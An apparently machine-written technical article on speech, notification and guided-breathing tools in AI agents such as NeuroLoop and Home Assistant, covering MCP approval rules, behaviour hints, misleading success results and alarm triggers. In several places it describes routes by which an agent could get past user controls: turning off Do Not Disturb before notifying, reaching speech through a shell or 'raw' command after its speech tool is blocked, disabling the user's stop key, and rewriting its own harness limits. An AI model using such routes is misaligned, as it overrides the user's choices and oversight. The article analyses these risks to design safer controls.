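# Speech, notifications and guided protocols as AI agent tools: effects on the user and ways to limit them

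## From a model's tool call to an effect on a person

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools and act on their results. Most of these tools handle data, for example by searching the web, editing files or querying a database. A smaller number affect people directly. A speech tool reads a sentence aloud through a loudspeaker, a notification tool makes a phone buzz, and a guided-protocol tool leads someone through a scripted sequence of timed instructions, such as a breathing exercise. NeuroLoop, an open-source agent that reads data from a brain-sensing headset, has all three.

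In engineering, an actuator is the part of a machine that moves something, such as a valve or a motor. In an AI agent, an actuator is a tool that affects something outside the software, in this case a person. The model's tool call passes through several programs before it affects the person, and any of them can stop it.

### One call from start to finish

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that turns some of that text into action. It builds the model's prompts, executes its tool calls and can refuse them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, makes the same distinction and notes that the harness, not the model, controls which actions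 the system permits and how it checks their execution.

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the harness lists and calls them. The newest version of the standard is dated 28 July 2026, and its chapter on tools is Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

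Suppose somebody asks an agent to say when the tea has steeped, and three minutes later a timer runs out. The harness has already fetched the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal account of the arguments the tool accepts. The harness puts these into the prompt. Those few lines may be all the model has to go on about the loudspeaker, with nothing on which room it stands in or who is there. The model then emits a tool call: a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, which the harness may execute. In MCP's format the core of it looks like this:

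```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "speak",
    "arguments": { "text": "Your tea is ready." }
  }
}
```

Nothing has reached the user yet. The harness can now check whether the tool exists, whether the arguments fit the schema, and whether its settings allow the call or require asking the user first. It also has to wait for the whole call. Models produce text piece by piece, so the arguments arrive in fragments, and the draft of version 1.1 of AG-UI, a protocol between agents and the applications people use, forbids acting on them before the call closes. Starting speech early would shorten the silence, but the user could hear "take the second tablet" before the rest of the instruction, "only if the pain comes back", has arrived.

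Once the call goes through, the server carries it out. *TTS MCP Server* (Malloy, 2026) documents one working example. The server immediately plays a short tone to cover the delay, then converts the text to audio, queues it and plays it. The call stays open until playback ends, typically 10 to 60 seconds later. The server splits longer texts into sentences and starts playing the first after a second or two, while it prepares the rest.

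The client then receives a result, which contains text and, if there was an error, a flag marking it. One turn of the loop ends when the harness adds this result to the model's context and the model produces its next output, which may be another call or a closing remark.

A tool's result contains very little information about the person. In Malloy's server, an utterance can have the status completed, playing, queued or unknown, none of which shows whether anyone heard it. A speech tool listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, returns "success: true" with the text and the voice's name as soon as its playback function finishes, even if the person is out of earshot. Some tools return a result earlier still, when they hand the action over (a fire-and-forget call). For all such cases, the AG-UI draft has a sensible rule that an application must not treat the absence of an error as proof of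 success.

Failed calls bring a further problem because they are usually retried. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. In the July 2026 version, a client that loses the response stream must also resend the request under a new number (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). This is harmless for a weather lookup. Malloy, however, deliberately lets audio keep playing after a client disconnects, because stopping mid-sentence would be jarring. If a client followed the July rule with a server built this way, the loudspeaker would say the same thing twice. That is harmless for a message about tea, but someone who hears "take your tablet now" twice might take a second dose.

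### What starts a call, and who agreed to it

A trigger is the event that leads to an action. It can be a request, a schedule, a sensor reading that crosses a threshold, or text the agent has read, including instructions an outsider planted in it (prompt injection). The tea example has two triggers, a request and then a timer. The less directly a trigger is connected to a request, the weaker the evidence that the person wants the action now.

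Consent can be fresh approval, given for this action, with these arguments, recently enough that circumstances have not changed, or standing permission, given once and applied to later actions without asking again. Standing permission seems to be the normal case. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) observed in a March post on the project's blog that most clients treat the installation of a server as the sign of trust and make no finer distinction afterwards. By that standard, someone who installs a speech server has agreed to whatever it later says aloud.

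"Circumstances" is the difficult word in the first definition. Before an agent deletes a file, the harness can check most of the circumstances that matter, because they are in the file system. But when the agent is about to speak, the relevant circumstances are in the room, such as whether a child has fallen asleep, a guest has arrived or the user is on a ladder, so an approval can become outdated without anything changing inside the computer.

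### Why nobody can roll back an effect on a person

A database can group several changes into a transaction and cancel them all if one fails. A file system can keep deleted files in a trash folder, and a backup can restore yesterday's version. In each case, the software keeps a copy of the earlier state and can put it back.

A harness cannot restore a person to an earlier state. A notification interrupts the user, and dismissing it does not bring back the lost time or train of thought. A spoken claim, such as "your concentration has been falling all week", changes what the listener believes. A later correction may not replace that belief, and the listener may already have acted on it. A breathing exercise affects the body directly, and if one step makes someone dizzy, changing or cancelling the next step does not undo the dizziness.

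Other tools can also have irreversible effects. A sent email can't be recalled, and a file deleted without a backup is gone. But a developer can usually build a reversible version of a file tool, whereas speech can be undone only before it plays. Malloy's server lets a client remove an item from the queue before anyone hears it. During playback, the same cancel command stops the sound at once and plays a tone like a needle scraping off a record, but it can't take back the words already spoken. When a long text is split into pieces, the command applies only to the final piece, and the earlier ones play to the end.

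These tools differ from others in two more ways. First, a loudspeaker reaches everyone within earshot, though at most one of them approved the call. If an agent reads out a message about a medical appointment, a visitor in the room hears it too. Second, the harness usually can't observe the effect of the call. An agent that edits a file can open it afterwards and compare it with what was intended, but an agent that speaks has only the system's own "completed" status. Unless the person replies or a sensor picks something up, the agent has no evidence of how the speech affected them.

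### A human in the loop, as MCP words it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes tools "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. The specification warns that there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop who can refuse a call. It also says applications should make clear which tools the model has, show a visual indicator when the model uses one, and ask the user for confirmation. The previous version, from November 2025, had the same wording.

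In technical standards, MUST in capitals marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The protocol uses SHOULD for keeping a human in the loop, and it doesn't mandate any particular way of involving the user. The chapter does require servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients must also distrust the labels that describe a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. Of these requirements, the rate limit most directly benefits the person affected by the calls, though the chapter gives no number for it.

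The recommendations also suit some tools better than others. A visual indicator helps a person who is looking at a screen, but people tend to use speech when they are not. Only the client's user can deny a tool call, so a bystander has no say. In a draft extension for file transfers, which Model Context Protocol maintainers described in November 2026, the application gets the user's approval before sending a file, and "agent policy" decides when no user is present. That rule is reasonable for a PDF but would need some thought for speech, because someone may still be in the room when no user is at the keyboard.

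Instead of a final result, a server can also return one marked "input_required" with a question for the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. If the client supports such questions, a speech server could send "read this aloud now?" just before playing anything. Under AG-UI's draft, an application must not represent a call as user-approved when it was not.

### The four behaviour hints

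MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool, which a client can use to decide which calls need a confirmation prompt. The definitions and defaults below come from Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a reference page of the official Python library, and the description of client behaviour comes from the maintainers' March post.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What a client might do if true |
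|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

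The second and third hints apply only when the first is false. The defaults are the most cautious values, so a client should treat a tool without labels as one that makes changes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. Many servers ship without labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

All four labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients must treat labels from untrusted servers as untrusted. The maintainers advise client developers to "keep your actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls", meaning code that behaves the same way regardless of the label or the model's output.

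### A spoken sentence under the four hints

A call to a speech tool can be dangerous even when every label is true, which is a different problem from the known one of servers that mislabel their tools. In a hypothetical case, an agent misreads a noisy signal from a chest strap and calls its speech tool with the text "Your heart rhythm looks abnormal. Stop what you are doing." while the user is halfway up a ladder.

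Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the C# library, explains that read-only tools do not create, update or delete data in any system. Speaking the sentence does none of these, so a developer can mark the tool read-only in good faith. The next two hints, which cover destructive and repeated calls, then no longer apply. If the developer fills them in anyway, speaking the sentence destroys nothing, and repeating it alters no record. If the voice software runs on the same machine and the tool contacts no outside service, its domain is closed as well. The sentence therefore looks harmless on all four hints, and a client that trusts the server may allow the call without a confirmation dialog.

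A developer could read "environment" to include the room, and Malloy comes closer to this reading when he labels his speech tool open-world because it drives physical speakers. He also labels it idempotent, which means a client can treat a retry as safe, although a person could then hear the same warning twice. The open-world label leads a client to inspect the tool's output, which for speech is a status message. Malloy applies the destructive label to the command that cancels speech. A client following the maintainers' suggestions would therefore warn the user before stopping speech, but no destructive label would prompt a warning before starting it.

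Oddly, a speech tool with no labels should get the most care, because the pessimistic defaults apply to it. The problem is that people designed the labels for files and online services, where it is reasonable to assume that an action does no harm if it changes no data.

MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post from a project that routes calls between MCP servers, describes a proposal for three new hints. One would declare whether a tool's effects can be undone. For a speech tool the answer would be no, and this would be the first hint to give true and useful information about such a tool. The other two would flag access to private data and the ability to send data out. All three grew out of a concern with data theft. None covers who will hear the speech, and it is unclear whether reading a private message aloud in front of a guest would count as sending data out.

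None of this is in the standard yet, and the July 2026 list of changes includes none to the four hints. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, set up a group to consider whether the hints serve developers well enough, but the group can only make recommendations. The maintainers plan to release the next version of the standard on 30 March 2027.

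## How agent frameworks expose speech, notification and protocol tools

The tea example used a tool that only produces speech. In NeuroLoop, the model uses the loudspeaker through a general command tool that also reads the headset, so permission for either action covers both. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation system, lets the owner allow or block each script separately.

### From the headset to the model

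*NeuroSkill™* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2026) describes two programs that run on the user's computer. The NeuroSkill app receives signals from a wearable headset over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or USB. It cleans and timestamps them, then converts them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar moments close together. It also stores labels, which are short notes that the user or the agent attaches to a moment in the recording. NeuroLoop, the harness, runs the language model. The model is local by default, so the whole system can work offline after the first downloads.

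The two programs communicate through a local server inside the app. A command-line program, `neuroskill`, offers most of the server's commands in a terminal, and text files called skills describe them to the model in plain English. Users who can't program can extend the system by adding another skill.

*NeuroLoop*, the README for NeuroSkill's harness, describes what happens each time the user sends a message. The harness fetches the current readings and adds them to the prompt. It then scans the message for more than 30 topics, such as stress, sleep or grief, and runs the matching commands before the model answers. If the message seems to ask for an exercise, the harness adds its full list of guided protocols. It also adds an index of the agent's capabilities and the agent's saved memory. The model has all of this material before it decides whether to call a tool, but the user sees only the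 readings.

Kosmyna and Hauptmann also let the agent rewrite much of this system, including the skill files and the harness's source code, but not its read-only core. The agent can therefore change any limit on speech or notifications that is outside that core.

### The inputs and results of `say`, `notify` and `run_protocol`

The `say` command speaks a sentence through a voice engine on the user's computer. NeuroSkill gives it two inputs, the text and an optional voice name. Without a name, the app uses the voice last chosen in its settings. A request to the server looks like this:

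```json
{ "command": "say", "text": "Time to stand up.", "voice": "Jasper" }
```

And this is the result:

```json
{ "command": "say", "ok": true, "spoken": "Time to stand up.", "voice": "Jasper" }
```

NeuroSkill's `say` command has no input for the volume, the loudspeaker, the intended listener or the time after which the sentence is no longer worth speaking. Its result has no identifier for the utterance, which a program would need to follow or cancel it. NeuroSkill also documents commands for calibration, timers and live data, but none of these stops speech.

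The `notify` command takes a title and an optional body, and returns its own name and `"ok": true`. It has no urgency level and no way for the user to reply. NeuroSkill's sample script responds to a positive result with the message "notification sent". This is accurate, but the operating system may still keep the notification off the screen if Do Not Disturb is on. NeuroSkill can turn on that mode by itself when the user's focus score stays high, so it could report success for a notification that its own setting had silenced.

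NeuroLoop's `run_protocol` tool delivers a guided protocol step by step after a single call. The README describes it as a multi-step session with notifications, timing and a label on the recording at each step. Kosmyna and Hauptmann demonstrate a session that also uses speech.

NeuroSkill's *NeuroLoop Protocol Repertoire* briefly describes what to build in `run_protocol` for each exercise, and the model writes the instructions and timings from that description. Two people who ask for the same breathing exercise could therefore get different steps. A user who agrees to "box breathing" has seen only the name, so they have not approved the steps themselves.

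The README and the capability index list no return value for `run_protocol` and no command for stopping it midway. If the call stays open until the last step, the model may be unable to respond when the user says "stop, I feel dizzy" during the exercise. If the call returns at the start, the model can talk over the exercise. A developer who adapts the tool should check which happens before trying it on anyone.

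### A success result before any sound

NeuroSkill returns the result of a `say` call immediately, without waiting for the speech to finish. The result's `spoken` field is misleading because the app has accepted the sentence, but the voice engine may not have produced any sound yet. On the first run, the app may also have to download a voice model of about 30 megabytes, which could delay the speech further.

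A result containing `"ok": true` and `"spoken"` gives a model good reason to treat the message as delivered, even if the computer is muted. The model might then write in its memory file that it warned the user about a missed dose, and treat that note as fact in the next session. Replacing `"spoken"` with a name such as `accepted` would be a small improvement.

Timing is also a problem. If the model guides someone's breathing with separate `say` calls for "breathe in" and "breathe out", both calls may return before the first sentence is over, and neither result shows when to issue the next instruction. A protocol runner with its own clock avoids this.

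Developers don't all use the term "fire-and-forget" the same way. *Announce Mode*, the documentation of a speech tool for coding agents, also uses it and explains that the agent expects no response. This could simply mean that the tool doesn't wait for the listener to answer. The tool returns the text "Spoke:" followed by the message, and may well do so after playback.

Waiting for playback to finish gives better evidence that an announcement was audible, but not proof. Home Assistant's *Assist satellite entity*, a page for developers of voice devices, states that an announcement function should return only when the device has finished playing. But in *Assist Satellite Announce stopped working without preannounce*, a thread on the project's forum, a user describes announcements that made no sound although the log showed that they had run. The fault appeared only when the opening chime was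 off, and two replies reported the same problem. A few forum posts can't show how common such faults are.

### One tool that reads and acts

Kosmyna and Hauptmann describe `say` and the notification function as tools, but in the current documentation neither is a separate tool for the model. NeuroSkill's *NeuroLoop Skill Index*, which the harness puts into the prompt on every turn, lists eight tools: `run_protocol`, one for labelling the recording, one for preparing a comparison in the background, two for memory, two for the web, and `neuroskill_run`, which runs any `neuroskill` command.

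The model can almost certainly speak, even though no speech tool appears in its list. The README's examples for `neuroskill_run` include `notify`, and the index's examples include trigger rules and Do Not Disturb. Neither list of examples is complete and neither names `say`, but the word "any" should cover it. The README also names `raw`, which forwards whatever command it receives to the server, and `say` is one of the server's commands.

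| Command within `neuroskill_run` | What it does | Possible effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | Returns the current readings | None directly |
| `sleep` | Summarises a night's sleep | None directly |
| `notify` | Sends a notification | Interrupts the user |
| `say` | Speaks a sentence | Reaches everyone within earshot |
| `hooks add` | Creates a rule that acts on later sensor data | Causes alerts when nobody has asked |
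| `dnd off` | Turns off Do Not Disturb | Lets notifications through |
| `raw` | Forwards any command to the server | Any of the above |

If a user gives `neuroskill_run` a standing permission so that the agent can answer questions such as "how did I sleep?", the permission also covers speech, notifications and new trigger rules. If the user blocks the tool instead, the agent can no longer look up anything beyond what the harness puts into the prompt. The harness could ask for approval before every call, but this would interrupt the user for each harmless lookup, and people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

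MCP's four behaviour hints would not solve this, because a server attaches them to a whole tool. A developer who labelled `neuroskill_run` honestly would have to describe the worst command it can run.

A better filter would check the command's arguments as well as its name, because `dnd` alone reads the Do Not Disturb settings, while `dnd on` and `dnd off` change them. With `raw`, the real command is inside JSON text. The safest rule is probably to allow a short list of exact read-only commands, block `raw`, and ask the user before running anything else.

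Even a careful filter can miss a combination of actions. Turning off Do Not Disturb looks like a change of settings, and sending a notification looks routine, but a model that does the first and then the second overrides the user's choice to silence notifications.

The README's security section lists several protections, but most of them guard the computer and its files. For instance, NeuroLoop prevents a command's arguments from running a second program, but this doesn't restrict `say`, which is a legitimate command. One protection that does help is that the tool for fetching web pages refuses addresses on the user's own machine, so the model can't use it as another route to the NeuroSkill server.

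The NeuroSkill app also has its own chat, separate from NeuroLoop, where the problem is worse. NeuroSkill lists ten tools for this chat, which the user enables in the settings. The description of one tool, `skill`, begins with "Query", which suggests reading, but the tool covers speech, trigger rules and Do Not Disturb. It has different names for reading the Do Not Disturb settings (`dnd`) and changing them (`dnd_set`), which makes a filter easier to write. But the chat also has a tool that runs shell commands. If a user switches off `skill` to keep the agent quiet and leaves the shell on, the model can still run `npx neuroskill say` through the shell.

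A general tool takes up less of the model's context than many specific ones, because each tool needs its own description. Kosmyna and Hauptmann stress that this space is limited. A general tool also gives the model access to new commands without extra code. Two tools, one for commands that read and one for commands that act, would keep most of these advantages and let the user leave the readings permanently available while deciding separately about speech.

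The user can also type `/say` or `/notify` directly into NeuroLoop. These slash commands run the same functions, but the user always triggers them. A harness can therefore allow them without asking for confirmation, even if it restricts the same functions much more when the model calls them.

### Scripts as tools in Home Assistant

Home Assistant gives language models access through its Assist API. According to its developer documentation, a model using this API has the same capabilities as the built-in assistant. The model can't perform administrative tasks, and it can reach only the entities that the owner has exposed. An entity is something the system can monitor or control, such as a lamp or a thermometer. NeuroLoop's index has no comparable separation, and the model can create a trigger rule with the same tool it uses to check a heart rate.

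Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains how owners can add to these capabilities with scripts, which are saved sequences of actions. The owner turns on each script for Assist individually in that script's settings. Home Assistant then presents the script to the model as a tool, with the script's input fields as the tool's arguments. The model chooses among these tools by their written descriptions.

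The model can't tell what a script does or when to use it unless the script has a description. Home Assistant advises owners to describe what the script does, when the model should run it and what to tell the user afterwards. Some model providers cut off or reject descriptions longer than about 1,024 characters, and the description of an input field must not exceed 128 characters. The model can have at most 128 tools, and the conversation fails with an error if there are more.

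The description is also a natural place for an owner to write restrictions. For a script that calls the family to dinner, it might read: "Announces dinner in every room. Use only when an adult asks, and never after eight." A model will usually follow this but isn't forced to. To guarantee the time limit, the owner can add a time check to the script itself, which applies whatever the model does.

This design largely avoids NeuroLoop's granularity problem, because an owner can expose the dinner announcement without exposing any other speech function. But the switch covers the whole script. If the owner exposes a "good night" script that turns off the lights and later adds a spoken reminder, the model can trigger that reminder under the old permission.

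Integrations, the components that connect Home Assistant to devices and services, can also add their own tools, so the tools available to the model depend partly on what the owner has installed. Any tool can access information about which device the user spoke to, whereas NeuroSkill's `say` doesn't receive this information. A Home Assistant developer could therefore write a speech tool that replies only in the room where the request came from, or offer the tool only when the request comes from certain devices.

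A script should also return a result. The owner can end it with a Stop action that carries a message about success or failure and, optionally, data for the model. According to Home Assistant, a model that receives no result may invent an answer or assume the script failed. If the script produces speech, assuming it failed can lead to unwanted repeats, as can a retry after a lost connection.

Home Assistant has copied MCP's four behaviour hints and their defaults, but it counts a tool as open-world only if the tool reaches outside Home Assistant. A loudspeaker that Home Assistant controls is presumably inside it, so an announcement tool could again be labelled closed-world. Home Assistant can also serve its tools to outside agents over MCP, and it passes these labels on to them.

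### Announcements, conversations and questions

Home Assistant plays speech through satellites, voice devices placed around the home. An owner can add three speech functions to an automation or to a script that the model can run.

The announce function plays a message without waiting for an answer. Home Assistant's *Announce on satellite* takes a text or an audio file, and an optional sound to play first. By default, this sound is a chime to let people know that a device is about to talk. The owner can replace it or switch it off.

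The start-conversation function speaks and then listens for a reply, which the agent handles. Home Assistant's *Start conversation on satellite* includes an input for background information that the agent receives but the user does not hear. This information is meant to help the agent understand a short reply such as "yes". In an example from Home Assistant's *Document Assist satellite ask_question*, the background information is that the user left the living-room lights on and is answering a question about turning them off.

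This is practical, but the agent interprets the user's "yes" using a text the user never heard. If the satellite asks "Shall I turn off the lights?" and the background text mentions the lights and the heating, the agent may take a "yes" as consent to both. Whoever writes such an automation should make sure both texts describe exactly the same action.

Home Assistant's stricter *Ask question on satellite* function lets the owner supply a list of possible answers, each with an identifier and sample sentences. Home Assistant matches the reply against this list and stores the result for the next steps of the automation. Fixed code can then decide what happens after a "no", without a language model. The owner has to anticipate likely phrasings, since someone may answer "not now" when the list contains only "no".

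In the forum thread *Voice 'ask_question' times out and automation flow stops*, a user reports that the automation stops if nobody answers. Stopping is right after a request for permission, because silence doesn't count as consent, but wrong after "Are you all right?" if the next step would have been to message a relative. The sample code in the thread includes a setting that lets the automation continue after an error. An automation that uses this setting needs to check for an empty answer before it does anything else.

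An owner can also put a question at the start of a script that the model can call. The model can start the script at any time, but the rest runs only if someone in the room agrees.

### Speech in general-purpose agents

General-purpose agents can get similar functions from add-ons. *TTS Voice Mode* is a skill file for an MCP server that gives an agent separate speech tools. `speak` adds a sentence to a queue and returns immediately. `speak_and_wait` returns when playback ends, and the skill recommends it for questions that need an answer. `stop_speaking` stops the current sentence and clears the queue. A harness can set a different permission for each of these tools, which NeuroLoop's single command tool does not allow.

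The server also lets the user press a key to stop the speech. The model has one tool that enables this key and another that disables it, so whether the user can silence the agent may depend on whether the model has enabled the key. A safer server would enable the key at launch and give the model no way to turn it off.

The speech tool in *Announce Mode* has two names, `qa_voice_announce` and `qa_voice_say`, so a user who wants to block it has to block both.

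Hermes Agent, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, can connect to NeuroSkill directly through a skill. *Neuroskill Bci*, Nous Research's documentation for the skill, lists `notify` and `raw` among its commands. Hermes Agent can use `raw` to send the server a `say` command, even if it has no speech tools of its own. Someone who installs the skill to ask about their sleep therefore also lets the agent use the loudspeaker.

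The table below compares these functions when a model calls them. A dash means that the documentation discussed above does not settle the point.

| Function | Does the call wait? | How to stop it | Approval by default | Built-in caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSkill `say` | No | – | None specific to speech | – |
| NeuroSkill `notify` | Not for the user to see it | – | None specific to notifications | – |
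| NeuroLoop `run_protocol` | – | – | Waits for the user to confirm, but can insist | 200 steps, 5 minutes per step |
| Home Assistant announce, in a script | Yes, until playback ends | – | Owner exposes the script once | 128 tools in total |
| Home Assistant ask question, in a script | Yes, for an answer | Stops if nobody answers | Owner exposes the script once | Time limit for the answer |
| `speak` in *TTS Voice Mode* | No | Stop tool, or a key if enabled | Depends on the client | – |
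| `speak_and_wait` in *TTS Voice Mode* | Yes, until playback ends | Stop tool, or a key if enabled | Depends on the client | – |
| *Announce Mode* | Not for a reply; playback unclear | – | Depends on the client | – |
| Hermes Agent with NeuroSkill's `raw` | No, for `say` | – | – | – |

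## What starts an action that nobody has just requested

A speech tool makes the same sound whether the user just asked for it or a loose electrode produced a false reading, but the likelihood that anyone wants to hear it depends on the trigger. When nobody has just made a request, the trigger can be a schedule, a sensor reading, planted text, words in a message about something else, or the model's own initiative.

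### Schedules

Schedules are the most predictable of these triggers. NeuroLoop, for example, reminds the user to calibrate the headset at most once every 24 hours. But a schedule doesn't reflect the user's current situation. A nine o'clock reminder to take a tablet helps a user who forgot it but could mislead one who took it at half past eight.

A model can also schedule actions itself. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardian Angel, a cheap health wristband with an agent that talks to the user over WhatsApp. When the model answers a question, it can schedule a reminder for later, so a question today may lead to a message next week that the user never asked for.

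A schedule can also start a check instead of a message. *SAGE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a sleep-care agent that uses data from a mattress sensor and a watch. Once a day, the agent runs a fixed set of database queries. It notifies the user only about a critical lack of sleep or a large change, such as a value more than 30% above or below the average for the past seven days. Otherwise it stays silent, which Lee and colleagues treat as a deliberate strategy.

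For someone who usually sleeps seven hours, the 30% rule would send a message after a night of less than 4.9 hours or more than 9.1. The weakness is that the average moves. After a week of five-hour nights, the average is five hours, and anything from 3.5 to 6.5 hours counts as normal. The rule would then send a message after a return to seven hours but not after another five-hour night. The separate rule about lack of sleep may catch the short nights, but Lee and colleagues give no number for it.

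They tested the agent on 90 synthetic questions about sleep data and left out the notifications, because fixed logic tends to run reliably. That is a fair reason not to test whether the code works, but it doesn't establish whether a 30% change identifies the nights people want to hear about.

### Sensor thresholds in the Hermes Agent skill

An action triggered by a sensor threshold at least depends on the user's present state. Nous Research wrote many such thresholds, as text instructions for the model, into the skill that connects Hermes Agent to NeuroSkill. Most of NeuroSkill's scores run from 0 to 1.

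| Reading | Threshold | Instruction in the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Above 0.60 | Warn of fatigue; suggest a reset exercise |
| Drowsiness | Above 0.70 | Mention it even if the user has not asked |
| Focus | Below 0.40 | Suggest a break or a guided protocol |
| Focus | Below 0.30, sustained | Mention it even if the user has not asked |
| Focus | Above 0.75 | Stay silent |
| Relaxation | Below 0.30 | Suggest a breathing exercise if stress is also high |
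| Cognitive load | Above 0.70, sustained | Suggest a break or writing everything down |
| Ratio of theta to beta brain waves | Above 1.5 | Suggest a focus exercise if focus is also low |
| Frontal alpha asymmetry (left-right difference in brain waves) | Below 0 | Suggest a "rebalancing" exercise |
| RMSSD (variation between heartbeats) | Below 25 ms | Suggest an exercise for the vagus nerve |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Below 3 dB | Treat the readings as unreliable; suggest moving the electrodes |

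Some of these instructions conflict. Suppose the user's focus score is 0.35 and they haven't mentioned their focus. One part of the skill lists the only occasions when the agent may mention the user's state, and 0.35 isn't low enough to qualify. Another part instructs the agent to suggest a protocol when the score is below 0.40. Its sample wording is clearly unprompted, since it begins by telling the user that their focus has been declining for 15 minutes. The model has to choose which instruction to follow. Nous Research requires the agent to ask before starting any protocol, so a wrong choice can lead to an unwanted offer but not an unwanted exercise.

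"Sustained" is also vague, because the skill gives no number of minutes. Zero is an odd threshold for the asymmetry score, since the sample reading in the skill is 0.042 and a small fluctuation could cross the threshold.

The rule to stay silent when the focus score is above 0.75 is sensible, since telling someone that they are concentrating well is likely to break their concentration. However, the rule relies on the same headset as the alerts. If a bad reading makes the focus score too high, the agent stays silent when speaking might have helped. The skill also has no instruction for what to do if the focus score is 0.80 but the heart rate looks alarming.

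Guardian Angel handles bad signals in the opposite way to the 3 dB rule. Its wristband uses low-cost sensors, and on a benchmark dataset a standard algorithm produced valid values for only 70.29% of the segments. Ahsan and colleagues instead give the raw signal to a language model and ask it to estimate heart rate and blood oxygen. This produces a value for every segment, which they describe as coverage, not accuracy.

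A plausible guess may be acceptable in a chart that someone looks at in the evening, but it is much riskier as a trigger. In Guardian Angel, another step uses the estimated values to decide whether a message is urgent. Urgent messages go through an extra quality check, but for a warning I would still rather have a gap in the data than an invented number, which could frighten someone.

### NeuroLoop's alerts and hooks

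NeuroLoop has its own triggers, which run as ordinary code without waiting for the model. NeuroSkill lists automatic pop-up messages for drowsiness, cognitive overload, unusual heart rates, deep relaxation, and sudden rises or drops in focus. Each rule has a cooldown, and the user can switch them all off with one command. The messages appear in the terminal, so they are less intrusive than speech. A sudden rise in focus triggers a message in NeuroLoop, while high focus is a reason for the Hermes Agent skill to say nothing, so two agents using the same headset could respond to the same moment in opposite ways.

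Sensor readings also trigger the app's automatic Do Not Disturb mode. According to NeuroSkill, the mode uses a rolling average of the focus score, so a single bad reading is unlikely to set it off. It can also turn the screen grey. If the mode turns on by mistake, the user may miss a wanted notification, such as a call from a child's school.

Hooks are trigger rules that the user or the model can add. Each has keywords, a scenario (cognitive, emotional, physical or any), a distance threshold between 0.01 and 1.0, and a command to run. When a hook fires, NeuroSkill records the matching label and a distance. This suggests that the app finds earlier labels related to the keywords, looks up the brain recordings from those moments and compares them with the current one. If the distance is small enough, the command runs.

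For instance, a user who has labelled several bad afternoons "stressed" could add a hook that sends a notification whenever their brain signal resembles those afternoons. The resemblance might have a cause other than stress, such as a clenched jaw or the way the headset sits. A higher threshold accepts looser matches and so produces more false alarms. NeuroSkill can suggest a threshold from the user's data and keeps a log of past triggers, which should help with tuning. But a distance of 0.2 is not a probability, so it doesn't show how often the hook is right.

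The labels can also be wrong. NeuroLoop silently labels moments that seem notable, and the model writes the label text. If the model misclassifies a sarcastic message as distress and labels the moment "overwhelmed", a hook may later use that recording as a reference, which could cause alerts for weeks.

Sometimes a bug in the code stops an alert from being sent. One of NeuroSkill's sample scripts is supposed to send an alert when focus drops below 0.4. It reads the relaxation score instead, then tests a focus value that it never set, so it would probably never alert anyone. A user who copied it might take the lack of alerts to mean that their focus had stayed above 0.4.

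### Words in a message and the model's own initiative

NeuroLoop's scan of each message for topics such as stress or grief only fetches data, so a false match can't trigger a sound by itself, but it can still influence the answer. If someone asks for help with a talk about grief, the word matches, and the harness may add personal history to the prompt. That history can make the model more likely to respond as if the user were grieving and offer an exercise they don't need.

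Users' own reports are better evidence. When a user writes "I can't concentrate", the Hermes Agent skill has the agent check the headset and suggest a protocol if the readings agree. If the readings look fine, the skill's explanation is that the problem may be motivational. That seems to put too much trust in the headset. NeuroSkill describes all its metrics as experimental and not clinically validated, and the user is surely a better judge of whether they can concentrate.

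The model's own initiative is harder to define. A model doesn't run until the harness calls it, so it can only add an unrequested action to a turn that something else started. NeuroLoop gives the model many chances to do this because every turn includes the current readings. If a user asks about a spreadsheet, the model also receives a drowsiness score and may comment on both. Kosmyna and Hauptmann present this proactivity as a central feature of the system.

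Models don't seem to be naturally good at judging when to speak up. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing models could use sensor data from everyday scenes, such as shopping or walking outdoors, to decide whether a person needed help and which tool to use. The models often offered help at the wrong moments and missed moments when it was needed.

### Why most alarms about a rare state are false

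Even a fairly good detector is usually wrong when the state it looks for is rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a user is severely drowsy 2% of the time. A detector notices this in 80% of the cases (its sensitivity), and gives a false alarm in 5% of the readings when the user is not drowsy. Over 10,000 five-second readings, or about 14 hours, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
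|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not drowsy | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, or about 25%, are correct, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to 9,800 readings while the 80% detection rate applies to just 200.

Even if the detector caught every drowsy moment, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%. Running the detector only after the user has mentioned being tired also helps. If the user is actually drowsy in 20% of those readings, 80% of the alarms will be correct, with no change to the detector.

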